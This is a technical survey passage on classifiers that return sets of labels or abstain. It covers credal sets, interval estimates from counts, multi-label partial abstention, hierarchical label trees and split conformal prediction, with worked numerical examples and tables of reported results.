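Training on noisy images helped more than changing the score. Networks trained this way did almost equally well on clean and noisy test images. Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights at random from learned distributions, performed better on images with unexpected noise than networks that switched off random connections. Their probabilities were also better calibrated. Tran and colleagues conclude that a cautious score has only a limited effect when the new images differ greatly from the training data.

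### No limit on errors

Even with perfect probabilities, maximising expected value does not guarantee an error rate below a chosen level. In the earlier clinic example, u65 and u80 both give one label to each of the first three groups of images and two to the fourth, with an average error of 14.5%. The third group has the highest error, 26%, but gets only one label because its second most probable label has a probability of 0.08. On DMOZ, sets chosen under u80 averaged 2.7 labels and missed the true category 48% of the time.

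Those errors are acceptable if the score reflects what the user wants, but that is hard to establish. Nobody has shown that a correct pair of diagnoses is worth 0.65 or 0.80 of a correct single one. The scores also give every wrong set 0, whatever its size, although testing for four wrong conditions costs a clinic more than testing for one. Corani and Antonucci recommend working out the utility with the person who will make the decisions. The choice of utility can change which method looks best. One of their classifiers based on credal sets was significantly better than another under u65, but not under u80. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) lets users set the balance between accuracy and precision when comparing classifiers.

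Even with a well-chosen utility, the classifier depends on one set of label probabilities. Mortier and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only aleatoric uncertainty. For the running example under u65, it returns {A, B} no matter how little data was used to estimate the five probabilities.

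## Classifiers that reason with sets of probabilities

A classifier that maximises expected utility treats its label probabilities as exact. A credal classifier instead uses a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions that it considers possible for the input. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.) The classifier returns one label if that label is the best choice under every distribution in the set, and several if the best choice depends on which distribution is correct.

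### What a single probability leaves out

Hüllermeier and Waegeman repeat an example in which a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may roughly guess 20% because she has little data. Neither number shows how much evidence is behind it. They grant that this difference in evidence may not matter to someone who has to choose an answer immediately, which is a common argument for using ordinary probabilities. It matters when a classifier can abstain, or when someone can collect more data first.

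Averaging the predictions of several models loses the same information. *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification* (Nguyen, 2024) compares two ensembles of 100 models for a problem with three labels. In one, half the models give the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and half give (0, 0.4, 0.6). In the other, every model gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Both ensembles average to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), but the models disagree only in the first.

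A credal set preserves the disagreement. Each label has a lower probability, the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and an upper probability, the largest. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* that if the set consists of a few models' predictions and their weighted averages, these extremes always occur at the models' own predictions. They can then be found by taking the minimum and maximum over the models.

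### Intervals from counts

The oldest credal classifiers get their intervals by counting. They use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley published in 1996. An ordinary Bayesian estimate of a label's frequency starts from a prior, which acts like some imaginary cases added to the real ones. Suppose there are s imaginary cases and a share t of them have the label. If n of N real cases also have it, the estimate is

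(n + st)/(N + s).

With little data, this depends heavily on t, which is a guess. Walley's model lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the estimate becomes an interval from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). Its width is s/(N + s), which shrinks as data accumulates. Common choices for s are 1 and 2. With s = 2, two samples with the same proportions give these intervals:

| Label | Share of cases | Interval from 10 cases | Interval from 1,000 cases |
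|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
| B | 40% | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.399 to 0.401 |
| C | 10% | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.100 to 0.102 |

After 10 cases, the probability intervals for A and B overlap, so either could be the more common label, but after 1,000 cases A is clearly ahead. With no cases, every label gets the interval from 0 to 1. A single uniform prior would instead give each of three labels a probability of one third, just as it would after thousands of evenly divided cases.

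Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier (2001) applies this to inputs with several features. It extends naive Bayes, which multiplies the frequency of each label by the frequency of each observed feature among cases with that label. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) lists the counts the classifier needs, which are the number of training cases with each label and the number of those that have each feature value.

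Suppose that in the sample of 10 patients, 3 of the 5 with A had a rash, 2 of the 4 with B had one, and the only patient with C did not. A new patient has a rash. Naive Bayes gives A a score of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, B a score of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and C a score of 0, so it returns A with a probability of 60%. Replacing each frequency with its interval gives these scores:

- A: from 5/12 × 3/7 = 0.18 to 7/12 × 5/7 = 0.42
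- B: from 4/12 × 2/6 = 0.11 to 6/12 × 4/6 = 0.33
- C: from 0 to 3/12 × 2/3 = 0.17

A's lowest score is just above C's highest but below B's highest, so the classifier returns {A, B}. With 100 times as many patients in the same proportions, A's lowest score would be 0.30 and B's highest 0.20, so the classifier would return A alone. Zaffalon's full method requires all the bounds to come from the same prior, which can give smaller sets, but here the sets are the same. Corani and Antonucci call a prediction like {A, B} prior-dependent, because the most probable label changes with the choice of prior.

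Counting works for tables with a modest number of features. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that most classifiers of this family are slow to train and not very accurate on large image collections. Neural networks therefore need other ways to build a credal set.

### From a credal set to a set of labels

There are three common rules for choosing labels when all errors cost the same:

- **Interval dominance** removes a label if another label's lower probability is above its upper probability.
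- **Maximality** removes a label if another label is more probable under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility** keeps a label only if it is the most probable one under at least one distribution in the set.

Maximality keeps every label that E-admissibility keeps, and interval dominance keeps every label that maximality keeps. Interval dominance can keep more labels than maximality. For example, suppose a credal set is built from two models that give labels A, B and C probabilities of (0.55, 0.45, 0) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). A's interval is 0.40 to 0.55, B's is 0.35 to 0.45 and C's is 0 to 0.25. Interval dominance removes C but keeps A and B, because their intervals overlap. Maximality keeps only A, because A is more probable than B in both models and therefore in every weighted average of them.

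That advantage disappears if the classifier stores only the intervals. The distribution (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) fits all three intervals and gives B the highest probability. Many neural methods treat every distribution that fits the intervals as possible, so they return more labels than the original models justify.

Maximality and E-admissibility differ only when some label is never the most probable, but no single rival is always more probable than it. Suppose two models give labels A, B and C the probabilities (0.64, 0.32, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.32, 0.64). B is more probable than C in the first model and more probable than A in the second, so maximality keeps all three labels. But in every weighted average of the two models, B has probability 0.32 and either A or C has at least 0.34, so E-admissibility removes B.

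To check E-admissibility, a classifier must search the weighted averages of the models as well as the individual models. In Nguyen's first ensemble, no single model ranks the second label first, but the average of all the models does. The classifier can search the averages by solving one linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) for each label. For maximality, comparing labels model by model is enough.

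In the running example, suppose the five probabilities are the average of three networks' predictions:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Network 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Network 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Interval** | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.42 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

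All three rules return {A, B}. The intervals of A and B overlap, and A is more probable than B in the first two networks but less probable in the third. C, D and E are less probable than A in every network. If all three networks had given the average probabilities, every rule would have returned A alone, despite its 50% chance of being wrong, because these rules respond to disagreement about which label is most probable, not to how probable it is.

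To allow for both, a classifier can choose the set of labels with the highest worst-case expected utility over the credal set. Under u65, the worst case is 0.38 for A, 0.51 for {A, B} and 0.43 for {A, B, C}. The classifier therefore chooses {A, B}, which beats A by a wider margin than it did with the average probabilities (0.52 to 0.50).

The credal set can also show why a prediction is uncertain. González-García and colleagues measure total uncertainty by how far the set is from certainty about any one label, and epistemic uncertainty by half the largest distance between two distributions in the set. With total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of labels), the running example has a total uncertainty of 0.62 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.12. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the networks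 agreed, so another test on the patient would probably help more than another thousand training images.

### Credal sets from neural networks

The most direct method trains an ensemble and takes the lowest and highest probability that its networks give each label. Some versions use only the convex hull of the networks' predictions, which consists of the predictions and their weighted averages. This preserves information about which labels are more probable than others. Credal Bayesian networks start from several priors instead of one. Interval networks directly produce a lower and an upper probability for each label. Their training loss applies to the upper probabilities on every example, but to the lower ones only on the examples with the highest loss.

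Each network in an ordinary ensemble is trained to fit the data as well as possible, so the networks tend to cluster near the best fit and miss other plausible models. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) defines more explicitly which models count as plausible. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed training labels, and its relative likelihood is that probability divided by the best model's likelihood. The credal set includes every model with a relative likelihood of at least α.

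A lower α gives a wider credal set. If a coin lands on heads 6 times in 10, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6, and a fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.5¹⁰/(0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) = 0.82. The fair coin is therefore in the credal set at α = 0.8 but not at α = 0.9, where the set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67.

Nobody can list every plausible neural network, so the researchers trained 20. They started the networks with extreme preferences for different labels and stopped training most of them early, at different levels of fit. This makes the ensemble more varied, but it still requires a lot of computation.

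*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) gets intervals from a single trained network. The method adds a constant to the network's raw score for one label on all training examples and finds how far the constant can move up or down before the relative likelihood drops below α. Applying the largest shift in each direction to the new input gives the ends of that label's interval. If α allowed a shift of 0.5 either way for both A and B in the running example, A's interval would be 0.38 to 0.62 and B's 0.21 to 0.41, almost the same as with the three networks.

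This method needs no retraining, so it also works for large models that few people could afford to retrain. The researchers applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text, and TabPFN, which classifies tables of data. However, it explores only one simple kind of change to the model. The limits on the shift come from the whole training set, so they are the same for familiar and unfamiliar images.

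Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the width depend on the input. Their method looks for training examples that the network represents similarly to the new one, counts them with more weight on closer matches, and builds the credal set from those weighted counts. At α = 0.95, a label that accounts for half of the weighted count gets these intervals:

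| Weighted count of similar examples | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.90 |

This brings back the main advantage of the imprecise Dirichlet model, which is that intervals widen where data is scarce. The method relies on the network to place similar inputs close together, and the researchers say this dependence needs more study.

They also tested credal sets in a simulated driving task. A short route through three hazardous squares had a better average reward than a detour, but ended in a crash on about 27% of drives. A planner that tried to avoid bad outcomes using single probability estimates still took the short route when its data contained no crashes, because it estimated the probability of a crash as zero. The same kind of planner never crashed when it used a credal set, however little data it had about the hazard.

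### How well neural credal sets perform

Checking whether a credal set contains the true label probabilities requires knowing those probabilities. In 2025, Löhr and colleagues approximated them with votes from many people, using about 51 votes per image for CIFAR-10 and 100 per sentence pair for ChaosNLI. The task in ChaosNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the average width of each method's intervals and how often its set contained the distribution of human votes.

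| Method | CIFAR-10: contains votes | CIFAR-10: width | ChaosNLI: contains votes | ChaosNLI: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval networks | 9% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 33% | 0.13 | 20% | 0.35 |
| Ensemble, convex hull | 0% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.39 |
| Ensemble, intervals | 45% | 0.04 | 45% | 0.39 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 58% | 0.11 | 41% | 0.37 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 75% | 0.23 | 85% | 0.69 |

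These figures measure whether the set contains a whole distribution, which is much harder than containing the true label. The votes are also a sample, so even an excellent method would miss some of them. Still, most of the sets miss the distribution more often than they contain it. Interval networks do badly on both datasets because their loss function pushes the lower and upper probabilities together until the interval is nearly a single number. The convex hull never contained the votes on CIFAR-10, although its intervals were as wide as the other ensemble's. With ten labels, the hull of 20 predictions fills only a tiny part of the space that the intervals allow.

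Relative likelihood reached 85% on ChaosNLI, but its intervals averaged 0.69 in width, which gives little information about the three labels. The wide sets also made unfamiliar images harder to recognise. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced the AUROC for telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images from 0.948 to 0.582, because predictions for familiar images were uncertain too.

In 2026, Löhr and colleagues tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could detect images from CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar. AUROC was 0.931 for the method that counts similar examples, 0.918 for the ordinary ensemble with intervals and 0.859 for decalibration. When the researchers corrupted images of blood cells, accuracy fell sharply. The older methods' credal sets grew only slightly, while the sets based on similar examples grew much more.

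Such comparisons depend on how one turns a credal set into an uncertainty score. These AUROC figures are based on the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. González-García and colleagues object that this difference has no clear meaning of its own. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) reports that the difference carries no information about epistemic uncertainty when there are only two labels.

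The geological study also compared the width of an ensemble's intervals with a score based on averaging the models. The width measured epistemic uncertainty better when the ensemble had few members but not when it had many, and this advantage did not depend on the amount of data. Adding a network can widen an interval but never narrow it, so a wide interval may reflect the number of networks trained, whereas the width in Walley's model depends only on s and the number of cases.

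### Belief functions

Belief-function classifiers are closely related to credal classifiers. They distribute a total weight of one over sets of labels instead of only single labels, so weight on {A, B} represents evidence that the answer is A or B without favouring either. The belief in a label is the weight on that label alone, and its plausibility is the total weight on all sets that include it.

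Suppose a classifier puts 0.4 on {A}, 0.4 on {A, B} and 0.2 on the full set of five conditions. A then has a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 1, B has 0 and 0.6, and the other three each have 0 and 0.2. Treating these as lower and upper probabilities gives a credal set, and interval dominance again returns {A, B}. But not every credal set can be written this way.

The number of possible sets is an obstacle because 10 labels have 1,023 non-empty sets, and each extra label roughly doubles that number. A recent neural version, the random-set network, outputs belief functions directly. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) left it out of its experiments because training it requires converting each label into a belief function, which did not suit the study's data.

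### What the answer guarantees

If the credal set contains the true label probabilities for an input, all three rules return a set that includes the most probable label. E-admissibility keeps the most probable label under each distribution in the credal set, including the true one, and the other two rules keep all of these labels and possibly more.

This guarantee concerns the most probable label, which may not be the true one. In the table with 1,000 cases, a credal classifier returns A alone and is wrong half the time. However, the credal set gives a lower limit on coverage. In the running example, every distribution in the credal set gives {A, B} a probability of at least 0.78, so if the credal set contains the true distribution, the patient has A or B with at least that probability.

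The condition is hard to check because most datasets record only one label per input. Hofman and colleagues note in their probly benchmark that a direct test needs data with known label distributions, such as votes from several annotators. On such data, the condition often fails. With the ordinary ensemble, it failed for more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. A set that misses the exact probabilities may still favour the right label.

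With enough data and a well-behaved model, sets based on relative likelihood approximate confidence regions, which contain the true model with a known frequency over repeated samples. For a single unknown probability, α = 0.15 corresponds to a confidence level of about 95%, and α = 0.8 to about 50%.

These levels don't carry over to the neural experiments. At α = 0.2, one CIFAR-10 network counted as plausible despite being only 49% accurate, compared with 94% for the best-fitting one. Over 50,000 training images, a network that poor would have a relative likelihood of almost zero, so the experiments presumably used a looser measure, such as an average per image. Löhr and colleagues' 2026 paper leaves open whether its credal sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction. Some researchers have already used conformal prediction to build credal sets from data with known label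 distributions.

### Too much caution

A credal classifier can also return so many labels that its answers are useless. A label stays in the set if a single distribution favours it, so one unusual model can keep it there. Nguyen shows how severe this can be with random forests, ensembles of decision trees. He built credal sets from 100 trees, chose labels by E-admissibility and scored the results with u65. For comparison, the last column shows a nondeterministic classifier, which chooses sets using a single distribution.

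| Dataset | Labels | All trees kept | Outlying trees dropped | Single distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli proteins | 8 | 43.6 | 87.1 | 85.5 |
| Skin diseases | 6 | 51.7 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Hand movements | 15 | 14.6 | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| Spoken vowels | 11 | 17.8 | 92.4 | 86.6 |
| Wine quality | 6 | 36.5 | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Image segments | 7 | 71.0 | 97.6 | 97.2 |

With all the trees, the classifier scored 17.8 on the vowel data. It would have scored 14.0 by returning all 11 labels every time, so most of its sets must have been nearly as uninformative as abstaining.

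Nguyen addresses this by measuring each tree's distance from a central distribution and building the credal set only from the closest trees. Cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out parts of the training data, determines how many trees to drop. The results in the table use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With squared distance, the credal classifier still did far better than with all the trees, but it scored lower than the nondeterministic classifier on five of the six datasets. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing the excess caution, and the advantage over a single distribution depends on the distance measure.

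Other adjustments include a smaller s in the imprecise Dirichlet model, a higher α for relative likelihood, and E-admissibility instead of interval dominance. Changing the decision rule discards no distributions, so the guarantee still holds. Adjustments that shrink the credal set make it more likely to exclude the true distribution. In the running example, network 3 is the furthest from the average by squared distance. Without it, A's interval is 0.50 to 0.62 and B's is 0.20 to 0.28, so all three rules return A alone. If network 3's probabilities were the correct ones, the classifier has left out the patient's most likely condition.

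## Partial answers when labels are structured

A classifier may have high confidence in part of an answer even when its confidence in the whole is low. A radiology system may classify two findings confidently and abstain on two others, and a wildlife classifier may identify an animal as a bird but not identify its species. Partial answers like these require labels with more structure than a flat list.

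### Several labels at once

A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, let it leave some of these decisions open. In the simplest version, a partial answer has a loss of

(number of wrong decisions) + c × (number of labels left open).

If a label has probability p of being present, deciding on it adds min(p, 1 − p) to the expected loss, and abstaining adds c. The classifier should therefore decide whenever min(p, 1 − p) ≤ c, which is Chow's rule applied to each label separately.

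Suppose a chest X-ray may show any of four findings:

| Finding | Probability | Chance of error if decided | c = 0.20 | c = 0.42 | c = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.95 | 0.05 | present | present | present |
| Enlarged heart | 0.60 | 0.40 | open | present | present |
| Pneumonia | 0.45 | 0.45 | open | open | absent |
| Broken rib | 0.05 | 0.05 | absent | absent | absent |
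| **Expected loss** | | | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

At c = 0.20, each of the classifier's two statements is wrong 5% of the time, so both are right at least 90% of the time. If it decided on all four findings, and they were independent, the whole report would be right only 30% of the time.

The rule holds whether or not the findings are independent, because this loss is a sum over labels. Independence matters for losses that depend on the labels jointly. *Multilabel Classification with Partial Abstention* (Nguyen and Hüllermeier, 2021) treats these at length. One of them assigns a loss of 1 to any answer with at least one mistake. At c = 0.42, deciding on all four findings minimizes this expected loss, at 0.70. Leaving pneumonia open would give 0.88. An answer that includes the enlarged heart is already likely to contain a mistake, and a second mistake adds no further loss.

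With K labels there are 3ᴷ possible partial answers. If the labels are independent, the classifier can sort them by probability and abstain on a block in the middle, which reduces the search to roughly K² candidates. The block need not be centred on 0.5. When the task is to rank labels with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and c is 0.03, the best partial answer ranks only the first and the last. It omits the 0.8 label, although it is more certain than the 0.3 label, because labels with very different probabilities are the easiest to put in order.

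Real labels are often dependent. In one of Nguyen and Hüllermeier's examples, an input has none of three labels with probability 1/4, and each of the four patterns with two or three labels has probability 3/16. Each label is therefore present with probability 9/16, so deciding label by label gives "all three", although "none" is the most probable pattern. A partial answer given label by label also can't express that two labels occur either together or not at all.

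The 2020 experiments used six public datasets, ranging from 502 songs with 174 possible labels to about 270,000 images with 81. A separate logistic regression estimated the probability of each label. Across the abstention penalties tested, partial answers often had a much lower loss than either predicting every label or abstaining on all of them. With exact probabilities, partial answers could never do worse on average than these two extremes, because both are among the options. The result therefore mainly shows that the estimated probabilities were good enough to use. The 2021 article added stronger classifiers and more loss functions, and reported similar results. The classifiers also abstained more on datasets where ordinary predictions had a higher loss.

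If the probabilities are accurate, which the method does not check, each decision is wrong with probability at most c. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) instead trains a model to decide when to abstain, using a surrogate loss for structured outputs. Its method encodes each label as a string of bits, such as three bits for eight labels, and abstains on the whole label if it would abstain on any bit.

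### Backing off in a tree of labels

Many sets of labels are organized in a tree, such as the biological classification of species. Each label is a leaf, and each node above the leaves stands for a group of labels. An answer that names a group is correct if the group contains the true label, but it is less informative than naming the label itself.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, imagine a brain scan for which a network gives three types of malignant tumour a probability of 0.33 each. A classifier that must name a type or refuse would probably refuse, although "malignant" has a probability of 0.99. Their rule, called climbing, works as follows:

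1. Adjust the label probabilities by temperature scaling.
2. Give each group the sum of its labels' probabilities.
3. Start at the most probable label and move up the tree until the probability reaches a threshold.

This works better when the tree groups together the labels that the classifier confuses. The next table shows the results of climbing two trees in the running example. The last column gives the smallest set of labels, chosen without a tree, whose total probability reaches the threshold.

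| Threshold | Tree with groups {A, B} and {C, D, E} | Tree with groups {A, C} and {B, D, E} | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B} |
| 0.75 | {A, B} | all five | {A, B} |
| 0.90 | all five | all five | {A, B, C} |

An alternative rule picks the most specific node anywhere in the tree that reaches the threshold. It can find groups that climbing misses. Suppose one label sits directly under the root with a probability of 0.30, and three others with 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 form a group with a total of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.6, climbing starts from the lone label and goes straight to the root, while the alternative returns the group. But at a threshold of 0.3 the alternative returns the lone label, so raising the threshold can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Climbing never does this, because it only moves to larger groups that contain the earlier answer.

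To measure how informative an answer is, Goren and colleagues use

specificity = 1 − log(labels in the answer) / log(all labels),

which is 1 for a single label and 0 for the root. (They call it hierarchical coverage.) They tested 1,115 networks on ImageNet and measured the area under the curve of error against specificity, where lower is better. Refusing outright, which counts as answering with the root, gave an average of 0.0423. The most-specific-node rule gave 0.0400 and climbing 0.0365. For six networks trained on photographs of plants and animals, climbing reduced the area by 24% compared with refusing.

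They also choose the threshold so that accuracy meets a target. For each labelled calibration image, they find the lowest threshold at which the answer would have been correct. They sort these values and, for a target of 95% and 5,000 images, take the 4,751st. If calibration and test images are exchangeable, accuracy is within a margin ε of the target with a chosen probability. In this example, ε is about half a percentage point at 90% probability. The guarantee covers average accuracy over all images, so accuracy may be much lower on some branches of the tree.

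The next table compares this method with DARTS, an earlier algorithm from 2012 that also trades accuracy against specificity. The label counts are geometric means calculated from the average specificity.

| Target accuracy | Climbing: specificity | Labels in a typical answer | DARTS: specificity | Labels in a typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 5 | 0.74 | 6 |
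| 99% | 0.40 | 63 | 0.22 | 219 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 | 166 | 0.13 | 407 |

Climbing missed these targets by an average of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.40 to 0.73 for DARTS, but its answers were very broad at a target of 99%. In the best cases, versions of CLIP with an added layer trained on ImageNet improved the area measure by more than 40% over ordinary networks of the same design.

A confidence threshold can also make a classifier stop too early. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that this often happens with a threshold of 0.9 because similar labels in the same group split the probability between them. The paper's alternative predicts a label at every level and moves down the tree until a finer prediction contradicts a coarser one. This method needs no threshold and reached deeper correct levels more reliably, but it has no accuracy guarantee.

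Most such tests assume that each photograph shows enough to determine its label. *RealBirdID* (2026), a bird identification benchmark, tests whether models can name the genus when the species may be impossible to determine. It also includes the reasons the species can't be determined.

### What an interpretable answer costs

A group such as "songbirds" is easier to understand than a list of 25 species, but it may contain hundreds of labels that the classifier has almost ruled out. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at a fixed coverage of 90% in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*. They limit the number of tree nodes needed to describe a set. In the running example with the second tree, {A, B, C} needs two nodes: the group {A, C} and the single label B.

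The table shows the average number of labels in a set. The two free-choice columns ignore the tree.

| Dataset | All labels | One node | Up to three nodes | Free, in order of probability | Free, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mouse brain cells | 93 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| DBpedia (text) | 219 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 44.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
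| PlantCLEF2015 | 1,000 | 520.9 | 389.7 | 44.1 | 25.5 |

The average of 0.9 is possible because the threshold rule can return empty sets. The tree-based methods also accumulate probability, so the fairest comparison is with the fourth column of numbers. On the plant photographs, restricting the answer to one node made the sets about twelve times as large. They averaged 521 of the 1,000 species, so many answers must have been little more specific than "a plant". The unrestricted sets were harder to describe, taking an average of 40 nodes each.

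The plant tree has only three levels (family, genus and species), so a classifier that can return only one node has to return the root when it confuses plants from different families. For one photograph of *Lotus corniculatus*, a yellow wildflower, that meant returning all 1,000 species. When allowed up to three nodes, the classifier returned three species that look alike, including the right one.

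Den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, let the number of nodes vary. Their method minimises the number of nodes in the answer plus β times the number of labels those nodes cover. On ImageNet, with a coverage target of 98%, they compared it with an ordinary conformal set and with the smallest single group containing that set:

| Answer | Nodes | Labels covered | Coverage |
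|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal set | 11.0 | 11.0 | 98.1% |
| Smallest single group containing it | 1.0 | 344.7 | 98.1% |
| Mixed labels and groups | 3.7 | 85.9 | 98.8% |

The mixed answer has the lowest penalty at β = 0.04, where one extra node adds as much to the penalty as 25 extra labels. Someone who has to test for every label in the answer would prefer the ordinary set.

Choosing among candidate sets after seeing the input could break the coverage guarantee. Den Hengst and colleagues avoid this by using the same threshold, calibrated on single labels, for every candidate. A group of labels is at least as probable as any label in it, so whenever the true label passes the threshold, every group containing it passes too.

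In a small preference study, annotators chose the mixed answers over the ordinary sets in 71% of cases on ImageNet and 57% on a text dataset. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and they could tell which method produced each answer.

### A partial order of labels

A classifier can also return an incomplete ranking, which places some labels above others but leaves some pairs unordered. *Reliable Multi-class Classification based on Pairwise Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Destercke and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for leaving a pair unordered. Two labels are equivalent if the evidence shows they are about equally probable, and incomparable if there is too little evidence to compare them.

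The method trains a separate classifier for each pair of labels. For the pair A and B, let h be the probability that a model gives to A, and r the model's relative likelihood, the measure of fit that some credal classifiers also use. The support for A is the largest value of min(r, 2h − 1) over all models, and the support for B is the largest value of min(r, 1 − 2h). These two numbers determine three degrees that sum to one:

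- **Lack of knowledge** is the smaller support. It is high when one plausible model favours A and another favours B.
- **Conflict** is one minus the larger support. It is high when every plausible model puts h near 0.5.
- **Preference** is the difference between the supports, in favour of the label with more.

In the running example, A accounts for 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30) = 62.5% of cases with either A or B. If the model is just a single unknown frequency, the degrees depend on the number of cases as follows:

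| Cases of A and B | Preference for A | Conflict | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 500 and 300 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The method then looks for the ordering that maximises the product of the degrees over all pairs. The ordering must be consistent, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A must be equivalent to C. The pairwise classifiers may violate this because they learn separately, so the search requires an integer program, an optimisation problem that can be slow to solve.

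With exact probabilities, preference exceeds conflict for a pair when one label is more than three times as probable as the other. If each pair were judged separately, A and B would be equivalent, and so would B and C, but A would be above C. The best consistent ordering puts A and B together at the top, then C, then D and E together. The final set contains every label with no other label above it, here {A, B}.

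Nguyen and colleagues give a five-label example where the top two labels are instead incomparable. The resulting set has the same form, but it reflects epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

The researchers compared the method with two others on 15 small datasets with 3 to 15 labels. The first always returned a single label, chosen by a vote over the pairs. The second was del Coz and colleagues' nondeterministic classifier, which chooses sets from a single probability distribution. All three used logistic regression for the pairs. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best.

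| Score | Partial order | Single label | Sets from one distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| u65 | 1.40 | 1.93 | 2.67 |
| u80 | 1.27 | 2.73 | 2.00 |

The partial order ranked first under both scores, but only two of its four leads were statistically significant, those over single labels under u80 and over the other sets under u65. When it returned several labels, they included the true one more than 80% of the time. Single-label predictions were much less accurate than usual on those inputs, so returning several labels there was justified. These are experimental results, and the method guarantees neither coverage nor a maximum error rate.

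The underlying classifier matters more than these differences. On the spoken-vowel data, the partial order scored 42.6 under u65, less than half the score of the random forests in Nguyen's later credal experiments. The pairwise approach also scales badly, since it needs 10 classifiers for five labels but 499,500 for 1,000 labels. The experiments scored only the set at the top of each ordering and did not test whether people can use the rest.

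## Conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. It adds a coverage guarantee to any classifier. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method returns sets of labels that contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even when the classifier's probabilities are poor, but the sets are then larger.

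### Split conformal prediction

The most common version splits the labelled data in two:

1. Train a classifier on the first part. The second part is the calibration set, with n examples.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate label fits an input. The simplest is 1 minus the label's probability.
3. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration example.
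4. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
5. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the five-condition classifier has nine calibration images, whose true labels score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.60, 0.74 and 0.93. In the running example, candidate label A scores 0.50, B scores 0.70, C scores 0.88, D scores 0.95 and E scores 0.97.

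| α | k | Threshold | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.35 | empty |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.60 | {A} |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.74 | {A, B} |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.93 | {A, B, C} |
| 0.05 | 10 | none | all five |

In the last row, k is 10 but there are only nine scores, so the classifier has to return every label. A useful threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which is 9 for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

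### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Examples drawn at random from one source meet this condition. The classifier was fixed without using any of these examples, so their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.

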